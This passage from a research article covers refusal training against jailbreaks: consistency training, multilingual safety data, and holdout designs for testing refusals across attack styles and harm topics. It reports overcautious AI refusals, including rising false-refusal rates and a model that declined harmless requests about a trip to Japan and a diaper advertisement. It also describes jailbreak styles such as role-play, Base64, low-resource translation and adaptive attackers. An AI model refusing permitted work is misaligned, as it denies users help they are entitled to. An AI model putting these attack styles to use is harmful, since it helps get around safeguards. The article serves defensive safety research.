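where h is the activation of the model in training and h₀ is the activation of the original model. The average runs over all layers, but only over the stretch of text with which both prompts end. A role-play prompt that finishes with the original request shares a long stretch with it. A Base64 version would share little more than the marker at the end of the prompt, so ACT has almost nothing to work with in the encoded row.

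The training requests came from HarmBench. The researchers disguised each one in several ways, including role-play, extra text before or after the request, and a long list of harmless requests with the harmful one hidden among them. They kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the disguised one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

This filter may have accidentally left some cells untrained. For example, if a model already refused every role-played weapons request, that cell would contribute nothing to its training. Such cells would make a poor holdout, because the model already refused those requests before the training.

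BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests. The next table shows the average success rate across ClearHarm and a second set of jailbreaks, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
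| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT stopped far more attacks, but the researchers report that it also made Gemini answer substantially fewer harmless prompts. The training data probably explains much of this drop. Because of the filter, every example paired a disguised harmful request with a refusal, so the model could fit the data equally well by refusing any prompt in an attack style or by ignoring the disguise. The researchers deliberately left out harmless examples to compare the methods in isolation, and they expect adding some to help. Consistency training could supply these examples, since the model's answer to a plain question about baking bread can serve as the target when a story character asks the same question.

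Some of Gemini's refusals suggest that it may be able to separate the role-play from the harmful request. It sometimes played its assigned character without providing the harmful information, and it did this more often after ACT than after BCT. A rule of refusing all role-play would not produce that behavior, but a flat refusal could come from either that rule or a rule of refusing harmful requests.

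The 5.7% attack success rate doesn't show how BCT handles unfamiliar attacks, because it averages over jailbreaks used in training and new ones. If three quarters of the attacks were familiar and succeeded 2% of the time, the unfamiliar quarter would have to succeed 16.8% of the time to give the same average. The test also used different collections of requests from those used in training and didn't control for harm topic, so a failure could come from a new attack style, a new topic or a new pairing of the two.

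### Training on the model's own attempts

Han and colleagues argue that BCT encourages memorization because it fine-tunes the model on a fixed set of answers. Their alternative, on-policy consistency training (OPCT), uses two copies of the model. One copy, the student, receives the disguised request and writes an answer. The other, the teacher, never changes. It receives the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the student's answer. For the word (strictly, the token) at position *i*, the difference is

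δᵢ = log p_student(yᵢ | disguised request, earlier words) − log p_teacher(yᵢ | plain request, earlier words).

If the student starts to give a harmful answer in character, the teacher assigns those words a very low probability, so δ is large and training makes the student less likely to write them. The student writes new answers at every step, so the corrections apply to mistakes it currently makes.

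One experiment used 200 HarmBench requests, 100 for training and 100 for testing. Each request had one disguise, either a role-play or an invented scenario. The experiment did not include ciphers or other attack styles. An answer counted as harmful only if a judge model rated it convincing and specific enough.

They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, using 15 of the test requests. Each attacker then had up to 40 attempts to break the defenses on each of 83 other requests. The table gives the attack success rates and scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

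| Model | Training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 31.6% | 95% | 89.2% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 16.9% | 87.6% |
| | OPCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 37.8% | 100% | 80.8% |
| | BCT | 4.1% | 12.0% | 57.4% |
| | OPCT | 0.0% | 1.2% | 59.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 36.2% | 94% | 90.6% |
| | BCT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| | OPCT | 1.1% | 0.0% | 88.4% |

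The paper's running text gives lower adaptive rates for BCT on the two Qwen models (12% and 4%), but OPCT does better in both versions.

On the fixed attacks, BCT and OPCT are about equally good. BCT's weakness appears only when the attacker can adapt, which seems to support the argument about memorization. But the adaptive test also allows many more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.46% chance of success, 40 attempts would succeed against

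1 − (1 − 0.0046)⁴⁰ ≈ 17%

of requests. Qwen3-4B's 0.0% and 16.9% under BCT could therefore come from the same small weakness, which a single attempt at each of about a hundred requests would usually miss. OPCT faced the same number of attempts, so its advantage on the Qwen models still counts.

BCT's perfect scores on gpt-oss-20b mean very little. The model's mathematics score fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, and its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 62.6% to 3.5%. A model in that state may be unable to give a useful answer to any request, harmful or not. With OPCT, Qwen3-8B also lost more than 20 points in mathematics, and Qwen3-4B's score on a test of following instructions fell from 84.3% to 68.4%. None of these tests uses harmless role-play, so they don't measure whether the OPCT models refuse role-play in general.

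In the grid, this is a random split within one row. The test requests are new, but they use the same style as the training requests, and Han and colleagues did not separate the two halves by topic. They could have come close to a combination holdout with a small change, by putting all the weapons requests in the test half so that training paired role-play only with other topics. The models' developers had presumably already trained them to refuse plain weapons requests, but may also have trained them on role-played ones.

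In another experiment, on safety warnings, Han and colleagues did use different safety domains for training and testing. A typical prompt asks for a toddler's snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes, which are a choking hazard. The teacher receives the relevant safety fact along with the question, while the student receives only the question and has to learn to mention the danger unprompted. On the new domains, OPCT did better than ordinary fine-tuning for two of three models and equally well for the third.

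That experiment tests warnings on held-out harm categories, and it suggests that OPCT extends a safety behavior to new topics at least as well as fine-tuning does. Warning is only loosely comparable to refusing, since a good answer about the snack can still offer a recipe. Llama-3.1-8B also became too cautious, and its score on similar harmless questions fell from 0.89 to 0.81 out of 1.

### Languages crossed with requests

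Translation can work as an attack style. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B gave harmful answers to none of the 200 HarmBench requests in the original English but to 13.7% of the translated versions. The effect depends on the model, since Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%).

To build multilingual training data, Neuwinger and colleagues separated the wording of each request from its harmful content. A language model replaced the harmful words with labeled blanks, translated the remaining text, and filled the blanks in the new language. For example, a request for a message urging students to bully a classmate became a template with blanks for the group, the activity and the victim. Filling those blanks with harmless words gives a harmless request with almost the same wording, and comparing the two requests can reveal whether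 a model relies on style when deciding to refuse.

One study expanded 2,500 English requests from WildGuardMix into 44 languages. It used 2,000 of these requests for training and 500 for testing, and kept every translation and paraphrase of a request in the same set. It also translated the 200 HarmBench requests into 60 languages, 16 of which were absent from the safety training, and used these translations only for testing.

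This design has no combination holdout, because every test request was new, both in the 44 languages used in training and in the 16 that were not. A combination holdout would need a request that appeared in training in German and French but not in Polish, while other training requests did appear in Polish. In a grid of languages by broad harm topics, instead of by individual requests, the 16 untrained languages are missing rows, much like attack families absent from training.

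The next table shows how often three models gave harmful answers to translated HarmBench requests before and after safety training. The training combined fine-tuning with training on preferences between answers. The last two columns show how often the models wrongly refused the matched harmless requests, averaged over languages.

| Model | Trained languages, before | After | Held-out languages, before | After | False refusals, before | After |
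|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% | 10.3% | 6.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 5.3% |

The models did almost as well in the held-out languages as in the trained ones, with gaps of at most 1.2 percentage points. This is much better than in the attack-family holdouts where models trained on direct requests still answered at least half of the cipher prompts. One likely reason is that the models had already learned to connect meanings across languages in pretraining. Another may be that they practiced refusing in 44 languages instead of in a single style. Neuwinger and colleagues did not vary the number of training languages in this comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the variety contributed.

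Some of Olmo's improvement may just come from refusing more often in general, since its false refusals rose from 2.7% to 19.8%. The measured false refusal rates are probably too high, though, because safety experts who reviewed a sample of the prompts labeled harmless agreed with only 65% of the labels. Apertus is the most convincing case, since its harmful answers and false refusals both fell.

Results were also worse than average in some languages. Apertus still gave harmful answers to 9.7% of requests in Zulu and 6.9% in Hausa, and without these two languages its held-out average would be 1.4%. The lack of a close relative in training doesn't explain the pattern well, since Basque and Georgian have no close relatives among the training languages and their rates were only 1.7% and 1.3%. Olmo's rate for Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though Amharic was in the safety training.

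Biochemical misuse was nearly held out of training, though not deliberately. Under Neuwinger and colleagues' labels, 22 of the 200 HarmBench requests fall into this topic, compared with only one of the 500 test requests from WildGuardMix. The 2,000 training requests came from the same pool as those 500, so they probably included only a handful on this topic. An average over all the HarmBench requests can't show how well refusals carried over to it.

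The study also includes attack styles in the ordinary sense. The training data had about 56,000 harmful requests inside jailbreak wrappers and about 22,000 harmless ones. On HarmBench requests in such wrappers, training lowered Apertus-8B's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to 0.2%. False refusals of wrapped harmless prompts rose from 5.3% to 20.5% after fine-tuning, then fell to 8.5% after preference training. Because the requests were also new, the result doesn't isolate the effect of an unseen combination of attack style and topic, but it shows that a model can refuse nearly all wrapped attacks while answering most harmless prompts in similar wrappers.

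### What paraphrases can and can't show

Neuwinger and colleagues wrote two paraphrases of each template in every language and compared them on seven released models that had not trained on the study's data. The results show how sensitive those models are to wording. Because the study did not train models on some paraphrases and test them on others, it does not show what the models would have learned from other templates.

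Sensitivity to paraphrasing depended on the kind of request. All seven models gave harmful answers more often to paraphrases of the WildGuardMix requests, which mostly have elaborate disguises. The largest increase was for Apertus-70B, from 11.7% to 15.4%. Paraphrasing the HarmBench requests produced no such increase. Neuwinger and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing a direct request mostly restates it, while paraphrasing a disguised one changes the disguise. If they are right, a paraphrase of a role-play prompt can be a slightly different attack style, even if it has the same label in the grid.

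The words in the blanks mattered too. Neuwinger and colleagues filled in each template up to five times and checked whether Apertus-70B gave harmful answers to all, some or none of the resulting prompts.

| Result for a template | Share of Apertus-70B's templates |
|---|---|
| No harmful answers | 74.2% |
| Harmful answers to some versions | 20.0% |
| Harmful answers to every version | 5.8% |

If the template made no difference and each version succeeded independently at the average rate for its language, only 0.14% of templates would have drawn a harmful answer every time. Some templates are therefore much more dangerous than others. But the templates that succeeded only with certain words produced 60% of the model's harmful answers, so the result also depends on the words.

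Two wordings can have the same average effect but succeed on different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general terms with local groups, institutions or events and kept the rest of the wording fixed. The two versions drew harmful answers about equally often, but of the requests that succeeded with at least one version, fewer than half succeeded with both. A model could therefore show the same unsafe-response rate in two cells for different reasons, and matching rates would not prove that it had learned one rule for both.

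### Do the drops in image experiments carry over?

Image experiments, such as the composition tests by Schott and colleagues, can have cleaner splits between training and test data than any of these three studies. Leaving one combination out of training can sharply lower accuracy, as it did for models trained in the ordinary way on Mahajan and colleagues' bird images.

But unlike in these tasks, a model can refuse an unseen combination by reusing an answer from training. Naming the size and shape of a small square requires it to recover both factors and combine them in an answer it never gave in training, whereas it can refuse a role-played weapons request with the same answer it gave to every other harmful combination. It can usually ignore the style, and it doesn't have to identify the exact topic as long as it recognizes the harm. A test on unseen combinations is therefore easier to pass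 for refusals than for image recognition, and how far image recognition drops is a poor predictor of how far refusals will drop.

A model sometimes has to understand an attack style before it can ignore it. It can't find the request in a Base64 prompt unless it recognizes the code and decodes it. Role-play takes less decoding, but the model still has to work out which parts of the story are real requests. The encoded row is closer to the image experiments than the role-play row is, because a model that can't recover the content can't judge it.

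Sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's opinion even when it is wrong, is a closer comparison than images. Here too the model should ignore part of the prompt, but the correct answer changes from question to question, so refusing everything doesn't work. Han and colleagues trained three models on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then tested them on new questions with varied suggestions. The models chose the user's answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after fine-tuning on fixed answers and 8.1% after OPCT. Their accuracy on questions without a suggestion hardly changed.

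Even on this test, a model could improve by learning to avoid whatever answer the user favors, because the user's suggestion was always wrong. Questions with correct suggestions would show whether a model does this, just as harmless role-play shows whether a model refuses every story.

In Wiedemer and colleagues' work with sprite images, each part had to appear with more than one partner, and this lesson carries over to refusals better than the others from image research. If a model has seen role-play only in fraud requests, adding role-played self-harm requests to its training can help it learn to ignore the story, and adding harmless role-play can help it learn not to refuse the story itself.

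## How should a fair comparison be built and scored?

In a fair comparison, every model gets the same test prompts and only the refusal training differs. If the test cell is role-played weapons requests, a researcher would fine-tune five copies of one model, each on a different part of the three-by-three grid. All five would then answer the same new prompts from the test cell.

| Training set | Split | Cells | Harmful prompts per cell | Total |
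|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | Random split | 9 | 200 | 1,800 |
| All but the test cell | Combination holdout | 8 | 225 | 1,800 |
| All but the role-play row | Attack-family holdout | 6 | 300 | 1,800 |
| All but the weapons column | Harm-category holdout | 6 | 300 | 1,800 |
| All but that row and column | Double holdout | 4 | 450 | 1,800 |

### Why the test cell stays fixed

If each model were instead tested on everything its training left out, the attack-family holdout would face all the role-played requests, and the harm-category holdout would face all the weapons requests, including the plain ones. Models usually refuse plain requests more reliably, so leaving out a harm category could look less harmful than leaving out an attack family just because its test was easier.

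*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) finds similar mismatches in published comparisons of attack success rates. The paper likens these mismatches to a medical study that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

Image researchers have used fixed test sets for years. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) arranged pictures in grids of object type by viewpoint. One grid had six kinds of toy vehicle photographed from six angles. The researchers set the test cells aside first, built several training sets from the remaining cells, and tested every network on the same held-out pictures.

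The random choices should match too. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) compares five versions of fine-tuning with each of five random seeds. For each seed, all five versions use the same draw of training examples, so a lucky draw can't favor one of them. In the grid, the researcher would draw prompts for all nine cells once per seed and build the five training sets from that draw.

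### Why removed examples need replacing

If the researcher only deleted cells, the double holdout would train on 800 harmful prompts and the full version on 1,800. That difference in size could change the results by itself. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that as more safety examples were added, safety improved by smaller amounts and false refusals increased. *DataRx* (2026) found a similar trade-off, but with one dataset, Aegis, a larger share of safety examples sometimes raised the attack success rate. The effect of size is therefore too irregular to subtract afterwards.

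Replacing the removed prompts with new ones from the remaining cells keeps the training set the same size but makes it less varied. Madan and colleagues kept the number of training images constant and found that networks did better on unseen combinations when those images covered more cells. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that training on more combinations helped with unseen ones, while training on more images of the same combinations did not. So a model trained on six cells might do worse than one trained on eight, whichever cells are missing.

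The diagonal holdout controls for this. It also trains on six cells, but it keeps two role-play cells and two weapons cells. If the attack-family holdout does worse than the diagonal one, the number of cells can't be the reason.

The researcher also has to decide when to stop training without looking at the held-out cell. Uselis and colleagues chose the version of each network that did best on the test combinations, to give the networks the best chance of succeeding. In a comparison of refusals, that choice would leak information about the held-out cell into the training procedure. It is safer to choose the stopping point using new prompts from the trained cells.

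### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Before refusal training, the model gives harmful answers to 40% of the test prompts. Training on all cells lowers the rate to 4%, a gain of 36 percentage points. The share of that gain that a holdout keeps is

(U₀ − U_holdout) ÷ (U₀ − U_all),

where U₀ is the unsafe-response rate before refusal training, U_holdout is the rate after training with the holdout, and U_all is the rate after training on all cells.

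| Training set | Unsafe responses | Gain in points | Share of full gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 4% | 36 | 100% |
| Combination holdout | 6% | 34 | 94% |
| Attack-family holdout | 22% | 18 | 50% |
| Harm-category holdout | 9% | 31 | 86% |
| Double holdout | 30% | 10 | 28% |

This pattern would show that the model learned to refuse role-played weapons requests mainly from refusals of other role-played requests. Compared with the combination holdout, removing the other two role-play cells raises the rate by 16 points, while removing the other two weapons cells raises it by only 3. Direct training on role-played weapons requests adds little once the model has examples of both other role-played requests and other weapons requests.

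Whether the two kinds of example appear to interact depends on the scale. Removing both raises the rate by 24 points, more than the 19 points (16 + 3) from adding the separate increases, so each kind seems to matter more when the other is missing. In log-odds, the sum of the separate increases (1.92) and the joint increase (1.90) are almost equal.

The pattern would not show that the model had combined style and topic, since it might refuse every request framed as a story. It also would not show that other combinations behave the same way. For example, a model might need topic examples more than style examples for encoded self-harm requests.

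A difference between harmful-answer rates of 4% and 6% could be due to chance. With 200 test prompts, that is 8 harmful answers against 12, and the usual 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +6 percentage points. With 1,000 prompts, the interval runs from just above 0 to about 4. Because all the models answer the same prompts, the researcher can also compare them prompt by prompt, which usually estimates the difference more precisely.

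More prompts don't remove the variation between training runs. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) reports an average standard deviation of 0.54 percentage points in attack success across three seeds, and a maximum of 1.16. Those figures come from one small model with 100 or 200 training pairs, so a grid experiment needs its own estimate of this variation. A simple way to report it is to give the range, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) does for harmfulness across five similarly fine-tuned models.

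### How false refusals could reverse the result

The researcher should also test all five models on harmless role-played questions about weapons, such as the museum question about storing old rifles. The next table adds invented false refusal rates. Its score is 100 minus the percentage of unsafe responses minus the percentage of false refusals, so a model that either refuses every request or complies with every request gets 0.

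| Training set | Unsafe responses | False refusals | Score | Share of full gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal training | 40% | 3% | 57 | 0% |
| All cells | 4% | 5% | 91 | 100% |
| Combination holdout | 6% | 45% | 49 | −24% |
| Attack-family holdout | 22% | 8% | 70 | 38% |
| Harm-category holdout | 9% | 7% | 84 | 79% |
| Double holdout | 30% | 4% | 66 | 26% |

The combination holdout drops from the best of the four holdouts to the worst, and scores below the model with no refusal training. This could happen if role-play and weapon words each made the model somewhat more likely to refuse, and only the two together were enough to cause a false refusal. The training data would not correct this, because a clean combination holdout also leaves out the harmless prompts in the test cell.

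The score counts a false refusal as heavily as a harmful answer, which a developer might not accept. If a false refusal counts *w* times as much, the combination holdout falls behind the harm-category holdout when

6 + 45*w* > 9 + 7*w*,

or when *w* is above about 0.08. It falls behind the attack-family holdout when *w* is above about 0.43. Publishing both error rates lets readers apply their own weights.

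Real models make mistakes of this kind. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes a model, SafeLM, that objected to the style of one request and the topic of another. It refused to write about a trip to Japan, saying that a Shakespearean style was "not appropriate", and refused to design a diaper advertisement, saying that it would not help with anything about children's products.

Harmless prompts in other cells help show what triggers false refusals. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses two sets of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks and one set of plain harmless prompts as a check. A high false refusal rate in the test cell alone would suggest that the model reacts to the pair of cues, while a high rate across the whole role-play row would suggest that it reacts to stories.

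### Rotating the held-out diagonal

Any single test cell may be unusual, so a larger experiment should test every cell. In a six-by-six grid, this would take 36 training runs if each run held out one cell, but only six if each held out a diagonal of six cells. Each number below shows which run leaves out that cell.

| | Topic 1 | Topic 2 | Topic 3 | Topic 4 | Topic 5 | Topic 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
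| **Style 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| **Style 2** | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Style 3** | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Style 4** | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Style 5** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| **Style 6** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Each number occurs once in every row and column. Every run therefore trains on 30 cells, with five topics for each style and five styles for each topic, and the trained cells stay connected. After six runs, each of the 36 cells has been held out once. Madan and colleagues also chose one test cell in each row and column.

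| Split | Training cells per run | Test cells per run | Runs to cover all 36 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 36 | 36 | 1 |
| Combination holdout, one diagonal | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Attack-family holdout, one row | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Harm-category holdout, one column | 30 | 6 | 6 |
| Double holdout, one row and one column | 25 | 1 | 36 |

The first four splits take 19 runs, or 95 with five seeds. They give four results for every cell on the same prompts, and all three holdouts use 30 cells for training. Adding the double holdout nearly triples the number of runs. Removing three rows and three columns at a time would cover the grid in four runs but leave only nine cells for training.

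The order of the styles and topics determines which cells are left out together, so the researcher should shuffle it for each seed. The six cells in one run also share a trained model, so an unlucky run could affect all of them. Thirty-six cell results from six runs are therefore weaker evidence than 36 independent experiments.

When combining cells, it is better to average the unsafe-response rates first and then calculate the share of the gain kept, because a single cell's share is unstable when the gain is small. For example, if full training lowers a cell's rate only from 3% to 2%, a one-point change in the holdout's rate would move the share by 100 percentage points.

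### Earlier safety training

The calculation so far attributes everything the model learned to the grid's training examples, but a released chat model has already had safety training from its developer, usually of unknown coverage. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety at One Shot* how easily the effects of that training can return. They fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, and then on a single refusal of a question about bypassing security checks. The table gives attack success rates on a broad set of harmful requests.

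| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The one refusal about computer security presumably restored behavior that Llama had already learned, since a single example could hardly have taught it to recognize every harm in the test. An optimization procedure picked that example from 256 candidates, so a refusal chosen at random might have less effect.

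In the invented comparison, the harm-category holdout kept 86% of the gain without any weapons examples. If the model had once learned to refuse weapons requests, the fraud and self-harm examples might only have restored that behavior. The starting rate of 40% doesn't rule this out, since Llama recovered from 95.5%. To check, the researcher could train another copy on a few refusals of plain fraud requests. If its rate on role-played weapons requests fell almost to 4%, the grid's other examples probably contributed little to the gain.

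Fine-tuning on harmless data can erode earlier safety training, as it did in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. The rate before refusal training should therefore be measured on a copy of the model trained on the experiment's harmless prompts but not its refusals.

Base models are a better starting point, but they already refuse some harmful requests. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, while both refused 3% of harmless ones. Some developers now add refusals to pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into dialogues in which an assistant declines requests about fraud, malware, physical harm and other topics. *Beyond Safe Data* lowered a base model's attack success rate from 9.89% to 1.01% by changing only its pretraining.

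Published training data makes it possible to tell more definitely which combinations a model has seen. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists the data used to turn Olmo 3, an open model, into a chat model. A safety dataset called CoCoNot makes up 10,957 of the about 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 2,203 of the about 150,000 preference pairs. A researcher could sort these into the grid of attack styles and harm topics to see which cells they fill. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three earlier stages of training for the base model, and the data for any of them could also contain refusals.

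### Pairs that cannot be formed

Some attack styles don't suit some topics. Rewording a request as a question about the past works for weapons, since someone can ask how people used to make them. It works badly for a request to write a threatening letter, because a historical account of such letters is not a threatening letter and may be harmless.

Maple and colleagues dealt with this problem partly through their choice of requests. For each hazard, two reviewers picked 24 of 75 candidates, favoring short, direct requests that many attacks could transform. When an attack still produced an invalid prompt, they replaced that prompt with one from a different attack in the same category. They also dropped the hazard of specialized advice, such as legal or medical advice, because the only safety requirement there is a disclaimer, which someone using a jailbreak would ignore.

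Each remedy has a drawback in a grid experiment. Results from adaptable requests may not apply to awkward ones. Substituting another attack can bring a second style into a cell, and the model may have trained on that style elsewhere. If a pair makes no sense, the researcher should exclude it from every training set and every test before seeing any results. In a six-by-six grid, the run that would have held out that pair tests only five cells, and each of the other runs has only four training cells for its style and four for its topic.

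The model that rewrites the prompts can also bias the results. Maple and colleagues discovered after their tests that a model used to generate one attack was also among the eight they tested. They warn that this may have made that model look more vulnerable than it was. A grid experiment should use separate models to write the prompts, answer them and judge the answers.

### How judging choices change the rates

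The same answers can give very different attack success rates depending on how they are scored. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, from October 2026, tested eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a search for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. This attack ranked first of the eight under the first two methods and last under the third.

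Many of the supposed successes contained no harmful help. In 31 of 50 answers, one model only translated the request back into English. Searching for refusal phrases in the encoded row of a grid would likewise count an answer as a success when the model had only decoded the request.

Better judges' verdicts still differ from human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on the same 400 answers. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of successful attacks a judge finds with the share of its reported successes that are real, ranged from 81.2% to 92.5%. On a harder set without outright refusals, only 64.7% of the successes one popular judge reported were real.

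A judge that makes the same errors for every model does not change the share of the gain kept. In the earlier formula for judge errors, *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*) × *u*, subtracting two rates removes *f*, and dividing one difference by another removes 1 − *m* − *f*. If the judge misses 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, the measured rates would be 42% before training, 13.2% after training on all cells and 14.8% after the combination holdout. The holdout would still keep 94% of the gain.

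A judge's errors don't cancel out when they differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both produce unsafe answers half the time. A judge with 80% accuracy on each could report rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two. In the invented comparison, suppose the judge misses 30% of the unsafe answers after the attack-family holdout and makes no other errors. The measured rate would be 15.4% instead of 22%, and the measured share of the gain kept would be 68% instead of 50%.

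Fine-tuning can cause such differences. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* does not search for refusal phrases because that method misses refusals by fine-tuned models, and the number it misses varies with the model's style. People should therefore label a sample of answers from each of the five models without knowing which model wrote them.

Responses also need separate labels for safety and refusal. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that models often gave safe answers without refusing. For one small model, harmful answers became less common during fine-tuning while compliance generally increased.

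The number of attempts each attack gets matters as much as the judge. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that rewrites requests beat one based on nested fiction 64% to 32% under the original settings. When both attacks were limited to five answers per request and the rewriting attack ran one search instead of five separate ones, it lost 16% to 66%.

The number of attempts also affects the results of the invented comparison. If each of ten attempts succeeded independently at the rates given earlier, and any success counted, the combination holdout would keep 81% of the gain instead of 94%, and the attack-family holdout would keep 12% instead of 50%. The researcher should fix the number of attempts in advance and use it for every model.

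### Reading the pattern of results

In the table below, "close" means an unsafe-response rate close to the rate after training on all cells, and "worse" means a rate higher than that by more than the variation between seeds. False refusals are rare unless noted.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Training on all cells hardly lowers the rate | The training is too weak for this cell, so the holdouts can't be compared | Whether more or better examples help |
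| All four holdouts are close | The model has a general idea of harm, or earlier safety training covers the cell | A copy trained on a few refusals from an unrelated cell |
| All four holdouts are close, with many false refusals everywhere | The model refuses almost anything | Plain harmless prompts on ordinary topics |
| Only the attack-family and double holdouts are worse | The model needs examples of the style but already recognizes the topic | Earlier training on the topic |
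| Only the harm-category and double holdouts are worse | The model needs examples of the topic but can already handle the style | Earlier training on the style |
| The combination holdout is close and the other three are worse | The model uses what it learned from both the style and the topic | Harmless prompts in the test cell, and other diagonals |
| The combination holdout is close, with many false refusals in the test cell only | The model reacts to the style and topic words together | Harmless prompts that share only the style or only the topic |
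| The combination holdout is worse, but the model refuses new harmful prompts in the trained cells | What the model learned about the style and the topic does not fully carry over to the new pair | The diagonal's other cells, and human labels for the answers |
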